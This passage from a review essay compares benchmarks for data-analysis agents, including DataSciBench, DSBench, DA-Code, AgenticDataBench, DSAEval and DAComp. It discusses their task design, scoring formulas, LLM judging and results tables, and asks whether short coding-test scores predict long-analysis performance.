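DeepAnalyze-8B's second place also calls for some caution, because its scores are identical to those its developers, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), had already published in *DeepAnalyze*, and because it ran in its own loop, without the scaffold the other models used. Still, its results show the benefit of grading the parts of a task separately. It beat GPT-4o on plot validity, 67.86% to 56.14%, although the DataSciBench paper says GPT-4o led on every metric. It did much worse on model accuracy, 33.33% to 57.67%. A developer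 could use these separate scores to decide what to train next, which a single pass or fail wouldn't allow.

The weak result for o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, may come partly from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability doesn't guarantee success at tasks that need careful instruction-following and planning. In one failure they publish, o1-mini was supposed to group data with K-means, but it removed missing values, duplicates and outliers and never did the grouping. In another, it should have drawn curves but returned cleaned data. The scaffold's example plan begins with "Preprocess and clean the data", and o1-mini seems to have followed that pattern even when the request didn't need it. The scaffold also requires plans in a strict format, which hurt weaker models. Of nine CodeLlama-7B outputs that the team examined, six had the wrong format.

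### Is DataSciBench less narrow than the others?

Three-quarters of DataSciBench comes from BigCodeBench, the kind of benchmark it was meant to improve on. The rewritten prompts often add files but no subtasks. For example, one original prompt asks for a function that finds sales files in a folder and plots each one by month. The new version is still one short task, but it names the folder and requires the agent to save each plot as an image.

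BigCodeBench prompts account for 1,363 of GPT-4o's 1,472 fully successful runs. This is probably one reason why DataSciBench scores correlate with BigCodeBench scores. Zhang and colleagues label the 167 BigCodeBench prompts easy, 30 handwritten ones medium and 25 deep-learning ones hard. GPT-4o's completion rate was 85.09% on the BigCodeBench prompts and 17.89% on the rest, although they write that it performed consistently across the levels.

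Solution length doesn't set DataSciBench apart either. By the team's own count, its solutions average 14.4 lines, against 28.4 for NaturalCodeBench and about 20 for DAEval. Line counts are a crude measure, since a long function can have a single purpose. But DAEval also requires about 1.8 values per question, not far from DataSciBench's 2.3 triples per prompt.

The 55 other prompts fit the team's description better. One of them gives the agent a table of sales and five steps: fill missing revenue with the median, replace extreme values, rescale two columns, fix the dates, and turn product and store codes into numbers. Each step reads the file the previous one saved, so a mistake in the first file can spoil the next four. But the prompt specifies most of the method, including the percentiles that define an extreme value, so it tests whether an agent can carry out a long plan more than whether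 it can make one.

These 55 prompts were hard for every model tested, and the highest success rate was 20.00%. With a different set of 55 prompts of the same kind, a score of 20% could easily move by five points in either direction, so the set is too small to distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-4-Turbo.

The criticism of the older benchmarks is partly fair. Text2Analysis asks for one operation, forecast or chart at a time. But its ground truth wasn't easy to obtain, and 12% of the sampled results were still wrong.

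MLAgentBench does have simple scoring and easy ground truth, but the work isn't narrow. The agent has one goal that takes many steps and gets no list of subtasks, so it has to plan more than most agents in DataSciBench. Zhang and colleagues also describe MLAgentBench inaccurately. Their comparison puts the average solution at 2.3 lines, which can't be right for scripts that train neural networks. It also lists text as the only data type, although the tasks include photographs and tables.

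Rahman and colleagues made a similar criticism in August 2026, naming MLAgentBench and DABstep among the tests that cover only isolated stages of the work. But their benchmark, DSAgentBench, doesn't score subtasks, and an agent can take any route as long as its final outputs pass. Grading subtasks requires defining them in advance, so an agent can lose points for finding a better order or skipping an intermediate file it doesn't need.

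*DeepAnalyze* gives some of the best evidence that joining subtasks is a separate skill. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first trained their model on individual skills such as reading tables and writing code, and it scored 15.34% on DABstep. After further training on complete multi-step tasks, it scored 38.88%. On WikiTQ, a set of questions about single tables, the same extra training raised the score only from 81.86% to 83.24%. A benchmark of single tasks would have missed most of the improvement. But DABstep showed it while grading only the final answer. A benchmark therefore doesn't need to grade each subtask to test whether an agent can join them, and subtask scores are mainly useful for finding where an agent failed.

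## The case for long analyses taken from real work

The prompts in DataSciBench name their output files, and the longer ones number the steps. Analysts seldom get such detailed instructions. They may receive a folder of files that don't quite match, some of them irrelevant, and a goal with no specified method. Some benchmark makers think data science is hard because of these conditions, so they take their tasks from professional work or from contests that resemble it. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of data agents, gives the main reason for testing whole analyses, which is that an agent that gets single operations right may still fail to combine them into a coherent analysis.

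Five benchmarks follow this view: DSBench and DA-Code from 2024, DAComp from December 2025, and DSAEval and AgenticDataBench from 2026. Long tasks take more time to write, check and run, so benchmarks tend to shrink as their tasks grow. Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DAComp*, compared several of them by the length of their solutions, and *AgenticDataBench* compared them by the size of their data:

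| Benchmark | Tasks | Lines per solution | Data per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, for comparison | 1,000 | 3.6 | not given |
| DSBench | 540 | 10–20 | 11.1 MB |
| DA-Code | 500 | 85 | 23.0 MB |
| AgenticDataBench | 344 | 113.6 | 493.4 MB |
| DAComp, analysis tasks | 100 | 433 | not given |
| DAComp, building a data pipeline | 30 | 2,296 | not given |

DSAEval doesn't fit the trend. It has 641 problems, a number its makers could afford because language models wrote the questions.

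### Finance contests in DSBench

DSBench has 466 analysis questions from ModelOff, a financial modelling contest, and 74 modelling tasks from Kaggle. According to Testini and colleagues, the analysis questions have long texts and several kinds of input, and can be solved in many ways. One problem may combine a spreadsheet, a written brief and an image.

Contests are a convenient source of realistic questions because the organisers have already written the problems and worked out the answers. In DSBench, an LLM judge compares each response with a human solution. This is much easier than marking a report, so the grades should be fairly reliable.

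Using long analyses reduces a benchmark's variety. *DSAEval* counts 112 datasets in DSBench. If each modelling task has its own dataset, the 466 analysis questions share the other 38, or about 12 questions per dataset. An agent that misreads one brief could get a dozen questions wrong at once, so the 466 questions give less certainty than 466 unrelated ones would.

The modelling tasks use different metrics, so DSBench converts them to one scale, the Relative Performance Gap. For each competition, the agent earns

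max(0, (p − b) / (g − b))

where p is the agent's result, b is a simple baseline's and g is the best result in the competition. The final score is the average over all 74. Suppose the baseline has an error of 0.20, the best entry has 0.10 and the agent has 0.16. The agent has covered 0.04 of the 0.10 between them, so it earns 40%. Despite the name, a larger "gap" is better. The scale is almost the same as the one Clark used for DrivenData's competitions, except that an agent that does worse than the baseline earns zero instead of a negative score.

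When DSBench was published in 2024, the best agent solved 159 of its 466 analysis questions (34.12%), and the best modelling score was 34.74%. A 2025 agent scored above 40% on the modelling tasks. These figures are out of date. Medal rates on MLE-bench, which also uses Kaggle competitions, have risen several-fold since 2024, so current agents would probably do far better on DSBench's modelling tasks.

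### Messy folders in DA-Code

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) objected in *DA-Code* that tests such as DS-1000 mostly require a model to translate explicit instructions into code. Their ten annotators collected real projects from Kaggle, GitHub and other sites, and mostly rewrote the explicit instructions as short, abstract goals. They kept the noise in the data and added files that a real project would contain, so a task has 5.7 files on average.

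The 500 tasks consist of 100 in data wrangling (cleaning, loading and transforming raw data), 100 in machine learning and 300 in exploratory analysis. The exploratory tasks cover table manipulation (73), insights (79), charts (70) and statistics (78).

In one DA-Code wrangling task, the only instruction is to sort the data in a folder and load it into a database with a predefined structure. The annotators' plan has eight steps. The agent has to find that the database needs five tables, notice that the files give the duration of each trip but not its hours and minutes, spot that the rain and snow columns don't match, merge five months of files, build a table of stations and write the SQL that inserts everything. It has to work out these steps from the files, whereas a DataSciBench prompt would probably have listed them.

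The agent works in a Linux sandbox. Each step is a Bash command, a Python script or an SQL query, and the agent has up to 20 steps of at most five minutes each. A program then grades the output. A table earns 1 if the columns named in the task match the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. For a chart, the grader extracts the plotted numbers and the settings from the plotting script, and both must match. Machine-learning tasks are scored on a scale like DSBench's, from 0 at a baseline to 1 at an upper limit.

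Exact matching suits tasks with one right answer, but not the insight tasks, which Huang and colleagues describe as having no clear solution and requiring the agent to make its own decisions. The annotators tried to prevent unfair failures by checking one another's tasks and looking for correct answers that the grader would reject. They didn't catch every problem, since *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing LLM judges, used only 50 DA-Code tasks, from the two categories it considered most reliable.

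GPT-4 had the highest score in 2024, 30.5%. It produced a result within the 20-step limit on 99.4% of the tasks, using 7.3 steps on average, but most of its results were wrong. It scored 48.4% on machine learning, 30.4% on wrangling and 24.6% on exploratory analysis. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did best on machine learning because models see more of it in training. The scoring rule probably also contributes, because only the machine-learning tasks give partial credit.

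Planning was only part of the difficulty for GPT-4. On a sample of 100 tasks, it scored 31.5% on its own and 39.7% when it received the annotators' plan. Even with the plan, it lost about 60% of the available points, so carrying out the steps was the larger problem.

Scores have risen since then. In February 2026, *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reported results for its own agent system on 52 hard tasks from DA-Code:

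| Model in the agent system | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% |

GPT-4 scored 23.4% on DA-Code's hard tasks in 2024, so the improvement is large. But the order of the top four means little, because only four tasks separate the first from the fourth. The paper also compares these results with a score of 31.5% for DA-Agent, the scaffold that Huang and colleagues built. That figure matches DA-Agent's score on the sample of mixed difficulty, so the comparison understates both the improvement made by later agents and the difficulty of the hard tasks.

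With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system called a language model only 3.7 times per task on average and took about nine minutes. So a task can be hard, with many files and a long solution, without requiring a long run.

### Measuring coverage with AgenticDataBench

DA-Code's annotators picked projects by hand, so it is hard to know which parts of data science the 500 tasks leave out. *AgenticDataBench*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese fintech company Ant Group, tries to measure this. Its unit is the skill, a recurring operation such as "Handling Missing Data". The team found its skills in three stages:

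1. It collected 6,510 data-science questions with good answers from Stack Overflow. A language model broke the answers into steps and described the skill behind each, which gave 29,602 descriptions.
2. A program grouped descriptions with similar meanings. A language model then split groups that mixed different skills and merged duplicates. The team could repeat this until the list was short enough.
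3. Experts reviewed the result and settled on 433 skills.

Thirty experts at Ant Group also spent more than 600 hours choosing 600 tasks from the company's own work. Many were near copies of one another with different settings, so the team selected 102 by repeatedly picking the task that added the most skills not yet covered.

Those 102 business tasks cover only 155 of the 433 skills. To cover the rest, the team generated 242 more tasks on 58 public datasets. For each one, a program chose a sequence of skills that tend to follow one another in real solutions. A language model turned the sequence into a workflow for a particular dataset, then wrote a task that the workflow would solve. Eight experts spent 960 hours correcting the tasks and writing solutions and graders.

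The whole benchmark took over 1,560 hours to build, or about 4.5 hours per task, compared with about 1.2 hours per problem for Lai and colleagues' DS-1000. Despite this effort, a language model wrote the requests for 70% of the tasks to fit existing workflows. These tasks may also require more skills than real work does. The average number of skills per task ranges from 12.9 to 20.8 across the five business areas and from 22.3 to 29.5 across the ten public areas.

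The list of skills has its own bias toward technical operations because it draws on Stack Overflow, where people go when their code doesn't work. The site has much less about deciding what to investigate or explaining a result to a manager. The generated tasks also had to have a verifiable answer, which excludes the most open-ended requests.

The team tested three models in four scaffolds. Each entry shows the average score and the cost of the model per task:

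| Scaffold | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 39.9% ($0.10) | 48.8% ($0.19) | 31.6% ($0.76) |
| Smolagents, a general scaffold | 47.1% ($0.07) | 43.8% ($0.26) | 46.7% ($1.66) |
| Claude Code | 40.9% ($0.12) | 44.3% ($0.32) | 46.6% ($0.47) |
| DA-Agent, from DA-Code | 44.4% ($0.06) | 44.8% ($0.11) | 46.1% ($0.52) |

More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. One run through all 344 tasks in Smolagents cost about $24 with Qwen3.5 and about $571 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher. Claude's low score in Codex seems to come from a mismatch between the model and the scaffold, since Claude often stopped early there without producing a solution.

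The team concludes that general-purpose scaffolds are more accurate than the specialised DA-Agent. This is true when each scaffold uses its best model, but the scores then differ by at most 2.7 points. Averaged over the three models, DA-Agent scores 45.1%, ahead of Claude Code at 43.9% and Codex at 40.1%. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) gives better evidence for the conclusion, from two other data benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a general coding agent clearly beat a specialised data agent on both. With the older o3, the specialised agent won on one of them, so the advantage of a general scaffold may depend on having a strong model.

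### What the skill scores can tell a developer

AgenticDataBench's skill labels are meant to show each agent's weaknesses. After a run, a language model compares the agent's solution with the reference and scores each skill the task required, giving lower scores for wrong or inefficient steps. Among common skills, agents were worst at aligning and merging data, making histograms and cleaning text. They averaged 0.11 out of 1 on statistical testing in the e-commerce tasks.

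Detailed results sometimes reveal why agents fail. Every language model did badly at training machine-learning models when it ran in DA-Agent, because that scaffold stops any step after one minute and the agents had to switch to simpler models that could finish in time. A total score of 46.1% would not reveal this problem, which a developer could fix by changing one setting.

The skill scores are still weaker evidence than the task scores. The team takes the broad agreement between the two as support for the skill scores, but some of that agreement is built in, because the model that assigns the skill scores is also given the task grader's result and the method aligns its scores with the task score. A task needs 23.5 skills on average, so the model also has to identify which of about two dozen operations caused a failure, and an early mistake can make every later step look wrong.

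### Images, deep learning and judged reports in DSAEval

Most of the benchmarks above concentrate on tables, and DA-Code forbids deep learning. *DSAEval* adds images, text and neural network training. It draws on more than 2,000 public datasets and competitions and on 50 textbooks, using the Kaggle notebooks with the most votes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 turned each case into a question, a line of reasoning and a reference answer. Two experts then checked the results for missing data, unclear questions and invalid answers. This screening removed 1,780 of the 2,421 candidates, which shows how unreliable the unscreened questions were.

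The agent works in a notebook on a machine with four high-end graphics processors. Questions about a dataset can build on earlier ones, and the agent's variables stay in memory between questions. The agent can also view its charts as images, so it can notice a curve in a scatter plot or a model that has stopped learning. At the end, it submits the notebook and a written report.

Two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, mark three things against the reference:

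overall score = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

DSAEval's judges should accept a method that differs from the reference if it is at least as good, which exact matching can't do. For example, one question asks the agent to compare the words in negative and positive reviews of the game *Animal Crossing* but doesn't define either group. The reference splits the reviews at the median grade, but an analyst could defend counting grades below 5 as negative, which would give different word counts. The question does prescribe the chart type and the software library, so DSAEval's requests aren't always as open as its grading.

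In the 2026 results for 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with 8.164 out of 10, followed by MiMo-V2-Pro with 7.912 and GPT-5.2 with 7.713. Two small models, Qwen3-VL-30B and Ministral-3-14B, scored 5.324 and 5.182. The models did best on tables and business data. Average scores were lower for images (6.31) and text (6.25), and lowest for the prediction tasks (6.03). All these models have successors, so the pattern will probably hold longer than the scores.

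Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $1.08 per task, or nearly $700 for the whole benchmark, while MiMo-V2-Flash cost less than a cent per task. These figures exclude the cost of GPUs, which a benchmark made up only of tables wouldn't need. Only part of this benchmark uses them, because 79.1% of its data is tabular.

The team tested whether seeing charts helps by running three models with and without images on four kinds of task. Scores were higher with images in all twelve comparisons, by between 2.04% and 11.30%, which is decent evidence of a small benefit. But the size of the benefit for any one model is uncertain, because the 90% confidence interval (the range of differences the data reasonably allow) reached zero or below in ten of the twelve comparisons after rounding.

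Some agents rarely draw charts unless told to. In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) let four models choose between text and charts on 200 analysis tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 drew charts on 98 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol on two. When the researchers made the choice for them, charts worked better for finding trends and anomalies, and text for reading exact values.

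*DSArena* (2026), which evaluates agents through human preferences, makes two objections to DSAEval. A fixed set of problems can leak into training data over time, and an LLM judge's score is only an indirect measure of what users value in their own work. DSAEval accepts the first point, noting that many of its notebooks are public, and proposes hidden or regularly replaced datasets. The second is harder to fix, because an employer may care most about whether a report is short and answers the question, and none of DSAEval's three scores measures that directly.

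### Building the tables and writing the report in DAComp

Analysts usually start from tables that somebody else has prepared. Lei and colleagues argue that a benchmark should also test this preparation, known as data engineering. Their benchmark, DAComp, has 110 engineering tasks and 100 analysis tasks. In 30 of the engineering tasks, the agent plans a design. In another 30, it builds a whole pipeline, a chain of programs that turns raw records into tables ready for analysis. In the other 50, it changes an existing pipeline to meet a new requirement.

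The structure of the engineering databases comes from 73 real business software projects, with about 400 columns each. The records are synthetic and were made consistent across tables, but they may lack some of the odd errors that build up in a company's data over years. The analysis tasks use 100 databases from the web, plus tables derived from the engineering projects.

One mistake early in a pipeline can make everything after it wrong. If a pipeline has four equally important tables, each made from the previous one, an error in the agent's code for the second table can also make the third and fourth wrong. DAComp therefore has three scores of increasing strictness.

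- The component score tests each piece of code on correct inputs. Three of the four pass, so the agent gets 75%.
- The cascading failure score tests the pipeline as the agent built it. Everything after the second table fails with it, so the agent gets 25%.
- The success rate requires every table to be right, so the agent gets 0%.

GPT-5, the best model in December 2025, had a component score of 61.98% on building pipelines but a cascading score of 30.79%. This supports Lei and colleagues' view that connecting the components is a separate difficulty from writing them. On changing existing pipelines, GPT-5 had a success rate of 20.00% with eight attempts at each task, or 10 of the 50. For these tasks, the team counted a cascading score of 80% or more as a success, so a task could count without a full score.

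The analysis tasks have no single right answer, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the reports in two ways. The first is a rubric that covers completeness, accuracy and insight, with about two-thirds of the weight on accuracy. Experts broke each question into parts, listed the reasonable methods for solving each part, and wrote separate criteria for each method. For example, an analyst might define a loyal customer by the number of orders or by the money spent, and a rubric could include correct figures for both. Gemini finds the method closest to the agent's and applies only the criteria for that method. An average task has about 13 methods and 22 criteria.

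The second part compares the agent's report with five prepared ones on readability, analytical depth and charts. For each quality, the judge calls the agent's report good (better), same or bad (worse), and the score is

max(0, better − worse) / 5

An agent that beats three reports, ties with one and loses to one gets a comparison score of (3 − 1)/5, or 40%. The final score is 0.6 times the rubric score plus 0.4 times the comparison score. If this agent also earned 60% on the rubric, its final score would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52%.

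A report as good as all five prepared ones scores zero on the comparison. The prepared reports combine several models' outputs, and a weak model that lost to most of them also got zero, however close it came. The low scores of 2025, which Lei and colleagues took as a sign of profound deficiencies in open-ended reasoning, are therefore partly a result of where the scale starts.

The table gives results from December 2025 in DA-Agent and results that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026 with a plain scaffold of their own:

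| Model | Date | Overall | Accuracy | Completeness | Insight | Charts | Depth | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Dec 2025 | 28.20 | 29.54 | 40.73 | 23.95 | 7.32 | 23.81 | 25.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dec 2025 | 34.70 | 30.30 | 45.43 | 41.45 | 13.40 | 35.75 | 51.60 |
| Kimi K2 | Dec 2025 | 41.89 | 33.56 | 52.31 | 46.82 | 14.40 | 63.75 | 62.20 |
| GPT-5 | Dec 2025 | 50.84 | 43.81 | 64.23 | 56.89 | 27.44 | 76.80 | 43.59 |
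| GPT-5.6 Luna | Oct 2026 | 54.32 | 46.61 | 66.21 | 65.45 | 7.66 | 80.74 | 83.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Oct 2026 | 69.84 | 52.55 | 70.27 | 68.85 | 62.80 | 89.00 | 90.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Oct 2026 | 73.24 | 58.04 | 71.74 | 72.42 | 61.80 | 93.00 | 94.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Oct 2026 | 82.23 | 67.80 | 83.91 | 81.77 | 75.72 | 94.44 | 98.00 |

The separate columns explain some odd totals. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote readable reports with few charts, and its chart score of 7.66 pulled its total far below GPT-5.6 Sol's. When Wang and colleagues gave it written advice, based on earlier runs, on when to use charts, its chart score rose to 27.61 and its total to 59.78.

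Lei and colleagues also sorted the analysis questions by purpose. The models did best when asked what had happened, and much worse when asked why or what to do about it. In 2023, He and colleagues had noted that tests with tables left out these kinds of question.

DAComp's realism makes its scores less certain. When Lei and colleagues had five judge models grade the same GPT-5 reports, the scores ranged from 53.72 to 71.57. The judges ranked the models being tested in almost the same order, so comparisons between those models are more reliable than any single percentage. Scores from different judges can't be compared.

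The comparison half of the score is already becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models, because those of October 2026 beat the fixed, prepared reports on readability and depth nearly every time. If the three compared qualities count equally, they account for about 60% of the difference between GPT-5's total and GPT-5.6 Sol's. Accuracy rose more slowly, from 43.81 to 58.04. A company choosing an agent for its own reports would learn more from the accuracy column than from the total, because wrong numbers in a fluent report are the mistakes a busy reader is least likely to catch.

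## Do code-generation scores predict data-analysis scores?

Testing a model on long analyses can cost hundreds of dollars, while testing it on short programs with hidden tests takes minutes and costs very little. If the code-generation scores predicted the data-analysis scores, developers could skip most of the long tests.

Code-generation scores predict data-analysis scores well when the models differ a lot in ability. The prediction is much weaker when the models are similar, as they usually are when somebody has to choose between them. Much of the evidence is also indirect, because many studies compare one coding test with another. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between a code-generation benchmark and a long-analysis benchmark such as DAComp for late-2026 models.

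### DataSciBench and two coding benchmarks

The most direct evidence that code-generation scores predict data-analysis scores comes from DataSciBench, the set of 222 prompts with a grade for every subtask. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on LiveCodeBench (programming contests) and BigCodeBench (short Python tasks that use libraries). They calculated the Pearson correlation and Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only how similarly two tests rank the models.

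| DataSciBench compared with | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.853 | 0.673 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.823 | 0.808 |

These correlations are high. With a Pearson correlation of 0.853, a linear fit on LiveCodeBench scores accounts for about 73% of the variation in DataSciBench scores. The lower rank correlation suggests that LiveCodeBench separates strong models from weak ones better than it orders the models in between.

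The 2026 version of the paper has the same four numbers even though Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues had added three models, so they probably didn't recalculate the numbers. Including GLM-4.6, which had an oddly low completion rate, could have changed the results.

The BigCodeBench figures overstate the case for prediction because three-quarters of DataSciBench's prompts are themselves rewritten BigCodeBench tasks. LiveCodeBench doesn't have this problem.

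Splitting DataSciBench by the source of its prompts gives a cleaner test. Eight of the models in the earlier results table have separate success rates for the 167 BigCodeBench prompts and for the other 55, which are closer to real analysis. The two sets of rates have a rank correlation of 0.69. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, for example, did better than GPT-4-Turbo on the BigCodeBench prompts but worse on the others. This is weak evidence because there are only eight models, and all of them did badly on the 55 prompts. They also all used the same scaffold, so any model that struggled with the scaffold's format would have lost points on both sets.

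A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 is also normal for benchmarks that have little in common. *Benchmark correlations*, a comparison by the AI research group Epoch AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. DataSciBench's correlations with BigCodeBench (0.808) and LiveCodeBench (0.673) are close to these same-category and different-category medians, respectively.

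### NaturalCodeBench with and without the weak models

The main evidence against code-generation scores predicting data-analysis scores comes from NaturalCodeBench, a benchmark of requests from real users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ranked 39 models on it and on HumanEval, and some models ranked very differently on the two. WizardCoder 34B ranked 10th on HumanEval and 20th on NaturalCodeBench, Phi 2.7B ranked 23rd and 33rd, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 18th and 8th. Both benchmarks are coding tests, so this is only indirect evidence about data analysis, although about a quarter of the NaturalCodeBench problems involve data science.

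Models with similar HumanEval scores can perform very differently on NaturalCodeBench. WizardCoder 34B and Claude 3 Sonnet got almost the same HumanEval score (73.2% and 73.0%), but WizardCoder solved 24.8% of NaturalCodeBench and Claude solved 38.9%. Phi 2.7B scored slightly higher than Code Llama 34B on HumanEval (53.7% and 51.8%) but far lower on NaturalCodeBench (4.2% and 21.8%).

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some models generalise badly or don't follow instructions well. In early experiments, models without instruction training could solve HumanEval problems after seeing a few examples in the prompt, but could not properly solve NaturalCodeBench problems this way. The other explanation is contamination, or training aimed too narrowly at HumanEval. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and Microsoft reported that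 some of Phi's synthetic training exercises resembled HumanEval problems.

Contamination is a plausible explanation for Phi's results, because both Phi models fell nine or ten places. But leaked problems don't always lead to a fall in rank, since GPT-4 rose from fifth on HumanEval to first on NaturalCodeBench. WizardCoder's results are also hard to explain by its training method alone, because the 34-billion-parameter version fell ten places and the 15-billion-parameter version fell only one. The rankings can't distinguish the effect of contamination from that of training method, because either would make a model look better on HumanEval than on requests from users.

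Despite these cases, the two rankings agree closely overall. The formula for Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For all 39 models, the squared differences add up to 818, which gives 1 − 4,908/59,280, or 0.92. (This corrects a misprint in the published ranks, which put Code Llama 13B 26th on HumanEval when its score makes it 27th.) For the top ten models on NaturalCodeBench, ranked again among themselves, the squared differences add up to 78, and the correlation is 1 − 468/990, or only 0.53.

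The top ten moved fewer places on average than the whole list did. Their correlation is lower because there are only ten places to move between. If a test ranked the models at random, the average squared difference would be (n² − 1)/6, which is 253.3 for 39 models and 16.5 for ten. The rank correlation measures how far the real differences fall below that level. The same thing happens in every part of the list:

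| Places on NaturalCodeBench | Models | Average squared difference | Average for a random order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | 39 | 21.0 | 253.3 | 0.92 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 7.8 | 16.5 | 0.53 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 0.58 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 3.8 | 16.5 | 0.77 |
| 31–39 | 9 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 0.32 |

Removing weak models from the list can lower the correlation, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The full list runs from GPT-4 down to the smallest CodeGen2 model, which solved no problems in NaturalCodeBench. Almost any programming test would rank GPT-4 above that model, and many such easy pairs produce a high correlation. Without the weak models, most of the remaining pairs are hard to rank, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a small difference between tests can reverse their order.

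The result also depends on how the top ten are chosen. The correlation is 0.81 for the top ten on HumanEval and 0.53 for the top ten on NaturalCodeBench. It is higher for the HumanEval group because that group includes models such as WizardCoder 34B that did badly on NaturalCodeBench, so its NaturalCodeBench scores span 28 points, compared with less than 16 for the other group. One model can also change the correlation substantially in a group this small. Without Llama 3 70B, which ranked much higher on HumanEval than on NaturalCodeBench, the correlation for the NaturalCodeBench top ten rises to 0.75.

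The wide range of model scores probably raised the DataSciBench correlations too. Success rates in the original paper ranged from 0.90% to 66.31%, so many pairs of models were easy to rank.

### Similar HumanEval scores, different DataSciBench scores

Seven models appear in the published results for both HumanEval and DataSciBench under the same name and size. The HumanEval and NaturalCodeBench scores below come from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, and the DataSciBench success rates from Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues:

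| Model (instruction-trained version) | HumanEval | NaturalCodeBench | DataSciBench success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 79.3% | 43.0% | 55.86% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 78.6% | 35.1% | 37.03% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 65.2% | 23.9% | 15.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 24.7% | 2.88% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 21.8% | 0.90% |
| Code Llama 13B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 10.49% |
| Code Llama 7B | 34.8% | 18.4% | 2.88% |

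The two larger DeepSeek-Coder models differ by about one HumanEval problem out of 164, but by almost 19 points on DataSciBench. A developer who saw only the HumanEval scores would reasonably have chosen the smaller, cheaper model. Code Llama 34B scores nine points higher than Code Llama 13B on HumanEval but far lower on DataSciBench, where the 34B model succeeded in only 20 of 2,220 runs.

Even so, HumanEval's rank correlation with DataSciBench across the seven models is 0.77. NaturalCodeBench's is 0.68, although its requests are more realistic and it does separate the two larger DeepSeek-Coder models. With seven models, this difference is too small to mean anything.

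DataSciBench's strict output format is a likely cause of the Code Llama result. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues attribute the 34B model's score mainly to its failure to format its output as the prompt required. They suggest that larger models may have seen so much data in one format that they struggle to write in another. This is a guess, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B is evidence against it as a general rule, since that model is about as large and was the best open model in the original comparison.

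Other results also suggest that a model can write code and still fail because of the scaffold. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 24.73% of DataSciBench attempts, against 2.88% for Llama 3 8B, a closely related model of the same size. This gap seems more likely to come from following the required format better than from a ninefold improvement in data analysis. Code Llama's large gain on DAEval after training on recorded agent runs supports the same interpretation.

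Format failures can make the correlation between coding and data analysis look too low or too high. It falls when a model fails the format on only one test, and rises, for a reason unrelated to analysis, when weak models fail it on both. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues note that the largest Code Llama they tested also failed to beat its smaller versions on LiveCodeBench, which might be an example of format failure on both tests.

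### Short coding tests and later agents

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2026) avoids some of these problems by looking at newer models and multi-step work. The researchers wanted to know which base model is worth turning into a coding agent. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't had the later training, called post-training, that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Most base models can't operate an agent's tools. When the team ran six of them on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software projects, five solved no tasks.

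Developers therefore need an easier test that predicts how the finished agent will perform. The team took ten base models and compared their scores on short coding tests with the scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The figures are rank correlations:

| Short test of the base model | Later score on SWE-bench Verified | Later score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
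|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-I (work out a program's input) | 0.394 | 0.201 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-O (work out a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench XFirst (complete code that depends on other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |

With ten models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the negative figures for HumanEval don't show that a good HumanEval score makes a worse agent. Only CRUXEval-O and RepoBench pass that threshold, and only in their correlations with SWE-bench Verified. The safe conclusion is that HumanEval and MBPP gave no useful information about these ten models.

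Yu and colleagues suggest range compression as one reason. The MBPP scores range from 67.2% to 86.0%, while the later SWE-bench Verified scores range from 38.8% to 80.6%, so a small error in an MBPP score can move a model several places in the ranking. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the RepoBench scores range only from 73.2% to 82.8%, and RepoBench was the best predictor of the six. The test's content probably matters too. RepoBench requires a model to use code from other files in a project, which is closer to an agent's work than writing one function from a description.

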